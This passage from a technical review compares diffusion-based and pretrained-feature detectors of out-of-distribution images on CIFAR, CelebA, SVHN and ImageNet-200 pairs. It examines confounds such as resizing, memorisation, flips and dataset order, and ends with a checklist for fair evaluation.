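Heng and colleagues' own results for DiffPath are much lower. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, their average over CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet is 0.607. Elsewhere they list 0.580 for CIFAR-100, so TinyImageNet must have scored about 0.63 if the average includes that figure. Resizing isn't the only difference between the tests, because Heng and colleagues used the ImageNet model with the corrected resizing, whereas Shoushtari and colleagues used a CelebA model.

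Some detectors do not respond to whatever distinguishes TinyImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DDPM-OOD scored 0.570 and LMD 0.592 on the same images. EigenScore, which uses the largest eigenvalues of the posterior covariance, scored 0.973, though Javid and colleagues later reported 0.899 for it. Their own detector, DUO, scored 0.952. EigenScore and DUO may also be partly detecting the shrinking.

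Shrinking TinyImageNet with several different filters would test whether the detector responds to image content or to the resizing filter. The content stays the same, so the AUROC should barely change. If it moves from 0.99 to 0.7, the detector was responding mainly to the filter.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

These two datasets have the same image size and a similar origin, so resizing can't help a detector here. Most detectors do badly. The figures below are from Javid and colleagues' comparison:

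| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.462 |
| LMD | 0.601 | 0.569 |
| GEPC | 0.582 | 0.427 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.475 |
| SCOPED | 0.553 | 0.446 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.535 | 0.483 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.642 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.657 |

With 500 images from each dataset, an AUROC near chance has a standard error of about 0.02, so GEPC's 0.427 is a small but real reversal. Projection Regret, which subtracts the error of a second restoration, lies in between, with 0.775 and 0.577 in its own paper.

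EigenScore and DUO clearly stand out in the first column. Both measure how strongly the denoiser or one of its layers responds to small changes, and one researcher worked on both methods, so confirmation by a separate group would be useful.

#### Could memorisation explain the gap?

A diffusion model may memorise some of its training images. If the ID test images were among them, a detector could distinguish memorised images from new ones without capturing anything about CIFAR-10 in general.

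This matters particularly for detectors that measure the posterior covariance. Suppose a model has memorised two training points, at 0 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.2. A noised point at 0 is very unlikely to have come from 1, so the posterior variance is about 0.000004. A noised point at 0.5 is equally likely to have come from either, so the variance is 0.25. The model would give this high variance to a new ID point in the middle, just as it would to an OOD point. The detector would therefore look perfect when tested on its training points but would reject new ID inputs in use.

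Shoushtari and colleagues trained their models on the official training splits. They tested on 500 ID images that did not overlap with the 500 in their validation set. They don't say whether these images came from the official test split, though that would be the natural choice. Javid and colleagues describe the ID images they used to calibrate DUO as held out.

The results for the reverse pair are evidence against memorisation as the main cause. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10, and they are the same size, so a similar model should memorise about as much of it. Memorisation would then raise the scores in both columns of the table, but EigenScore and DUO reach only about 0.65 in the second. The earlier explanation, that CIFAR-100's hundred classes leave fewer gaps for unfamiliar objects, fits these scores better.

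Running the detector with CIFAR-10 training images as ID data and CIFAR-10 test images as OOD data is a direct test that takes little compute. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the detector doesn't separate training images from test images, and a much higher AUROC means that every test on training images is unreliable.

Heng and colleagues plotted their first comparison of likelihood, rate of change and curvature on the training sets of CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The likelihood's AUROC was only 0.091, so memorisation can't have raised it much.

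### Mirrored and upside-down images

A flipped image has the same brightness, contrast and colours as the original, and flipping involves no resizing. Flips therefore test whether a detector responds to the arrangement of the picture. Graham and colleagues flipped the images of four ID datasets and compared DDPM-OOD with several other detectors. The third column below gives results from restoring the image from timestep 250 only and using squared error.

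| ID data and type of flip | DDPM-OOD | One noise level | Density of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, top to bottom | 0.886 | 0.810 | 0.671 |
| FashionMNIST, left to right | 0.651 | 0.642 | 0.553 |
| CelebA, top to bottom | 0.933 | 0.781 | 0.696 |
| CelebA, left to right | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.499 |
| CIFAR-10, top to bottom | 0.632 | 0.542 | 0.510 |
| CIFAR-10, left to right | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
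| SVHN, top to bottom | 0.582 | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| SVHN, left to right | 0.616 | 0.527 | 0.509 |

Chance results on mirrored faces and CIFAR-10 photographs are reasonable, because those images are still normal after mirroring. Mirrored house numbers should be detectable, since most digits are no longer valid when reversed, but DDPM-OOD only reaches 0.616. Leaving out the noise levels above timestep 400 raises this to about 0.67, probably because the high levels add little except random variation.

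In the same paper, density of states scored 0.964 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN but performed at chance on upside-down CIFAR-10 images. A detector can therefore separate two datasets almost perfectly and still fail to detect images that are upside down.

Results on mirrored images are hard to interpret without knowing how the diffusion model was trained. Many training programs mirror images at random to add variety. A model trained this way learns that mirrored images are normal, so a detector that uses it should score 0.5 on them, which is chance level.

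### Why the order of the datasets matters

Averaging the results of the eight detectors in Javid and colleagues' comparison gives a rough ranking of the dataset pairs. The lowest and highest results are in brackets.

| Datasets A and B | A as ID data | B as ID data |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.95 (0.89–1.00) | 0.84 (0.64–0.94) |
| CelebA and CIFAR-100 | 0.94 (0.85–1.00) | 0.61 (0.43–0.89) |
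| CelebA and SVHN | 0.95 (0.88–1.00) | 0.86 (0.33–1.00) |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.91 (0.78–1.00) | 0.81 (0.66–0.99) |
| SVHN and CIFAR-100 | 0.91 (0.75–0.99) | 0.73 (0.58–0.87) |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 0.65 (0.54–0.88) | 0.52 (0.43–0.66) |

Detection is easiest when the ID data are narrow, such as faces or house numbers, and the OOD data are varied. It is hardest when the ID data are varied, and CIFAR-100 as ID data gives the lowest average against every other dataset. The gap between CelebA and SVHN comes mostly from DiffPath's disputed result of 0.328. Without that result, the second average would be 0.93.

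The asymmetry arises because the detector has data from only one of the two sources. Someone who knew both densities could rank inputs by the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Swapping the datasets would invert this ratio and also swap which inputs should rank high, so the AUROC would be the same in both orders.

A detector that has only the ID density lacks this symmetry. For example, if the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data follow N(0, 9), flagging values far from zero gives an AUROC of 0.80, which is the best possible. If the two distributions are swapped, values far from zero still have the lowest ID density, but the OOD values now tend to be closer to zero, so the same rule gives 0.20.

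A paper's average therefore depends heavily on which pairs it includes. Almost any detector looks good on a benchmark that uses CelebA and SVHN as ID data, but most look useless when the ID data is CIFAR-100. For someone building a detector, the most useful results come from pairs that resemble their own task. A factory camera that sees one product is more like the CelebA pairs, while a service that accepts any photograph is more like CIFAR-100, or harder.

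### Detectors built on pretrained image features

Barkley and colleagues leave the diffusion model out altogether in one of their 2026 tests. They use DINOv3, a family of image encoders that turn a picture into a vector of features and that learned from unlabelled images. The detector runs each ID image through the frozen encoder and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features. For a new image with features z, it returns the squared Mahalanobis distance

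(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

which is large if z is far from the mean in a direction where ID images vary little. This takes one forward pass, and like the best diffusion detectors it needs no class labels. The results for three sizes of encoder are:

| ID vs OOD | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.923 | 0.970 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-100 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
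| ImageNet-200 vs SSB-hard | 0.714 | 0.795 | 0.865 |
| ImageNet-200 vs NINCO | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.908 |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and SSB-hard and NINCO contain photographs of other, often similar, objects. For the smaller datasets, Barkley and colleagues reduced all images to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging them, following Heng and colleagues' correction, so unequal blur doesn't explain the results.

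On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the large encoder scores 0.970, well above DUO's 0.876. The difference is larger on the reverse pair, where Barkley and colleagues report 0.943 for ReSCOPED, a version of SCOPED that works on the encoder's features, against 0.657 for DUO. ReSCOPED isn't training-free, because it trains a small diffusion model on the features, which takes about two minutes.

ReSCOPED's statistic is far more elaborate than a Mahalanobis distance, but the choice between them hardly matters when the features are good. ReSCOPED's average on the two ImageNet-200 tests is 0.093 lower than the Mahalanobis distance's with the small encoder, but only 0.005 lower with the large one. Results from reconstruction detectors also suggest that features matter more than the rest of the method, since replacing squared error with LPIPS improved these detectors more than changing how they damage the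 image.

The comparison is unequal because DINOv3 was trained on far more images than any of these diffusion models, and those images probably include most of the objects in both CIFAR datasets. This hardly matters for checking ordinary photographs, since the encoder already exists and takes little compute to run, but it does matter for scans, radar images or robot recordings, which are unlike the photographs used to train such encoders. Barkley and colleagues didn't test any of these, and a diffusion model trained on the right data may still do better there.

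Heng and colleagues report an average of 0.845 for DiffPath-6D, which uses a diffusion model, on a test they describe as TinyImageNet vs SSB-hard and NINCO. On ImageNet-200 against the same two collections, the large encoder averages 0.887 and the base encoder 0.797. These averages may not be directly comparable, because the ID images and their sizes may differ between the two tests, and DiffPath's base dataset was ImageNet itself.

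### Do the detectors answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Yucen Lily Li et al., 2025) argues mainly against detectors built on classifiers, and a better benchmark would not remove its objection. Some of these detectors measure how unsure the classifier is about the class, and others measure how far an input's features are from those of the ID data. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has features that separate cats from dogs. The paper argues that larger models and more data don't fix this, and that generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

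The objection also applies to diffusion models. Reconstruction error measures how hard an image is to restore, and the length of a noise prediction measures how much of the image the network predicts to be noise. Images of house numbers are out-of-distribution for CIFAR-10 but easy to denoise. A high AUROC on a pair of datasets shows that the statistic differs between them, but gives little evidence of why.

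One reply is that no detector could reliably detect inputs from every foreign source. For any detector, a foreign source could produce only those ID-like images that the detector ranks in the more normal half. The detector's AUROC against that source would be 0.25. Graham and colleagues also cite theoretical work which concludes that unsupervised detectors will always be vulnerable to some OOD data. If every detector has such gaps, it is more useful to ask whether they matter for the inputs likely to turn up.

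Barkley and colleagues' results offer a different kind of partial answer. The aeroplane goes unnoticed because the classifier only had to learn what separates cats from dogs. An encoder trained on a very broad collection of images has had to represent many more differences, and the large DINOv3 model does separate similar datasets well. But it still measures a distance between features, which doesn't determine whether an unusual dog should count as out-of-distribution.

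A third reply is that a detector should be judged by its purpose. A hospital needs to know when its classifier is likely to get a scan wrong, whether the scan comes from a new machine or a familiar one. For such a user, it would be better to measure how many of the classifier's errors the detector catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The papers compared here mostly report AUROCs for telling one dataset from another, so this evidence is largely missing.

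I find the objection convincing as a limit on what the benchmarks can prove.

 It is weaker as a reason not to use a detector, since a test that catches the likely faults is still useful.

### A checklist for a fair test

1. Reproduce a published result before comparing detectors. For DDPM-OOD, an AUROC far below 0.9 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN suggests a mistake in the rerun.
2. Give each detector the kind of base model it was designed for, and mark every figure copied from another paper.
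3. Prepare ID and OOD images with the same code, and repeat the test with a different resizing filter.
4. Use ID test images that neither the diffusion model nor the calibration has seen. Check that the detector can't separate ID training images from ID test images.
5. Test both orders of each pair, and report the worst result along with the average.
6. Include at least one pair with similar content, and flipped copies if flipping makes the images abnormal.
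7. Run a Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features as a baseline.
8. Use enough images. With 500 from each source, the standard error is about 0.02 near chance and 0.01 at an AUROC of 0.94, so a lead of 0.01 on one pair means little.
9. Fix all settings before looking at the OOD results.
10. If the detector protects another system, count how many of that system's errors it catches.
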